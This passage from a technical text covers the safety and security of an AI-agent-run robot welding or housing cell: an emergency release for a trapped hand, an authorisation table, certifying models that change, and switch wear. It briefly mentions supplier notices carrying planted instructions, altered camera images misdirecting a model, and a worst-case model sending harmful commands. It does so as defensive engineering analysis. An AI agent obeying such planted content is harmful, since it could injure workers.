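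Protective measures can also give attackers new routes into a system. In *Impact of security on safety*, Karachristou and Clark analyse an arc-welding cell for the same project and give the example of a camera that recognises authorised users, which keeps other people out but is also another device to attack. They therefore repeat the threat analysis after adding protections and whenever the system changes. For an AI agent, connecting a new tool or document source would be such a change.

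### A trapped hand and a locked pendant

Karachristou and Clark recommend checking continuously that the person using the robot is authorised, for example with a wearable device. If the housing cell adopted this, the teach pendant could lock whenever it lost contact with an authorised technician's tag.

The arm then traps a worker's hand against the fixture. The worker presses the emergency stop, which stops the arm but doesn't release the hand. A colleague tries to move the arm away with the pendant, but it stays locked because the colleague has no tag. The only technician on duty is at the other end of the building. The emergency stop and the pendant lock have both worked as designed, but together they prevent the colleague from freeing the hand.

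Removing the pendant's lock would free a trapped hand sooner, but would also let anyone who picks up the pendant change the robot arm's settings. A better solution is to separate the actions needed in an emergency from those that give control of the robot. The safety engineer lists the actions that must work immediately, and the security engineer considers how someone could misuse each one.

| Action | Authorisation | Remaining risk |
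|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | None | Anyone in the cell can halt production |
| Moving the arm by hand with the motors off | None | The arm may sag when its brakes release |
| Restarting the arm | Technician's tag, and sensors confirm that the cell is empty | Someone with a stolen tag could restart an empty cell |
| Changing a safety limit | Personal login and a second person's approval | Two people could approve a wrong value |

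The release should be a mechanical control beside the arm, so a network intruder cannot operate it. Using it should block a restart until a technician has inspected the cell. A prankster could use it to stop the line, but that risk is acceptable because delaying a rescue would be much more serious.

The plant then has to test the release with the heaviest part in the gripper, because an arm that sags could crush the hand further. Workers on every shift should practise using the release, because the people nearest to an accident may not have taken part in the analysis.

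### Certifying a system that changes every month

A conventional robot program may stay the same for years, but the housing cell's agent could receive a new prompt or model every month, so a year-old certificate would describe a system no longer in use. Plants can freeze the AI and validate each new version, or certify an independent safety layer and let the AI change.

Freezing keeps the plant on the version it tested. It is the better choice for an AI system that performs a safety function, such as Neuromeka's monitor. But if an agent changes often, the plant has to stop production often to validate it. If each validation stops the housing cell for two eight-hour shifts, monthly updates would reduce output by 17,280 housings a year, while validating four times a year would reduce it by 5,760.

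Freezing an agent provides a stable version to test, but the agent's behaviour can still change. It reads new documents and may store new memories, so a supplier's notice that arrives after the test can lead to a command nobody saw during validation. The agent also stays vulnerable to attacks discovered since its release, and the model's supplier may withdraw it.

Supporters of an independent safety layer can point to the Machinery Regulation, which, according to Gowling WLG, requires machinery with self-evolving behaviour to stay within defined limits however that behaviour develops. In the housing cell, the layer would include the safety controller, the scanner and the PLC's rules about which program may run. The integrator would assess the most dangerous behaviour these allow, rather than try to predict what a particular model will do.

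This approach works only if the layer covers every serious hazard, including those a speed limit does not prevent, such as a gripper opening too early. Covering them requires more interlocks or fewer choices for the agent, which may remove some of the benefit of using an agent.

A new model can also wear out the layer. For safety parts that wear with use, such as the switches that cut motor power, engineers limit the service life to

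**T = B / n**

where B is the number of operations by which 10% of such parts have failed dangerously, and n is the number of operations per year. Suppose B is 400,000 and the cell runs 250 days a year. At 10 safety stops a day, the limit is 160 years. If a new version of the agent keeps pushing against the limits and causes 100 stops a day, it falls to 16 years, and some robot arms run longer than that. The safety layer is the same, but an assumption behind its certificate has changed.

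A plant can combine the two approaches by deciding in advance what each kind of change requires. The table applies where the safety layer covers all serious hazards of the agent's permitted actions.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | Tests of normal tasks and planted instructions |
| New model version | The same tests, plus a count of safety stops during the first week |
| New tool or wider permissions | The risk assessment for everything the agent can now do |
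| New robot program | The risk assessment, with tests of contact force and stopping distance where they apply |
| Retrained network that detects people | Full validation of the safety function |

The integrator can check the table's assumption by supposing that the next model will send the most harmful sequence of commands its tools permit. If the worker would still be safe, the plant has good grounds for changing the model without a new safety assessment. The agent in the housing cell could pass this check if it can only choose among a few tested programs and the PLC blocks each one whenever running it would be unsafe.

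Compliance would be much harder with a vision-language-action model that controls every movement. The integrator would have to assume that the model might move the sharp housing along any path the safety controller allows, including one past the worker's face. Unless the plant can rule out such paths, it would have to keep people away while the arm moves. Freezing the model would not remove this need, because an altered camera image can misdirect even a version that passed every test.
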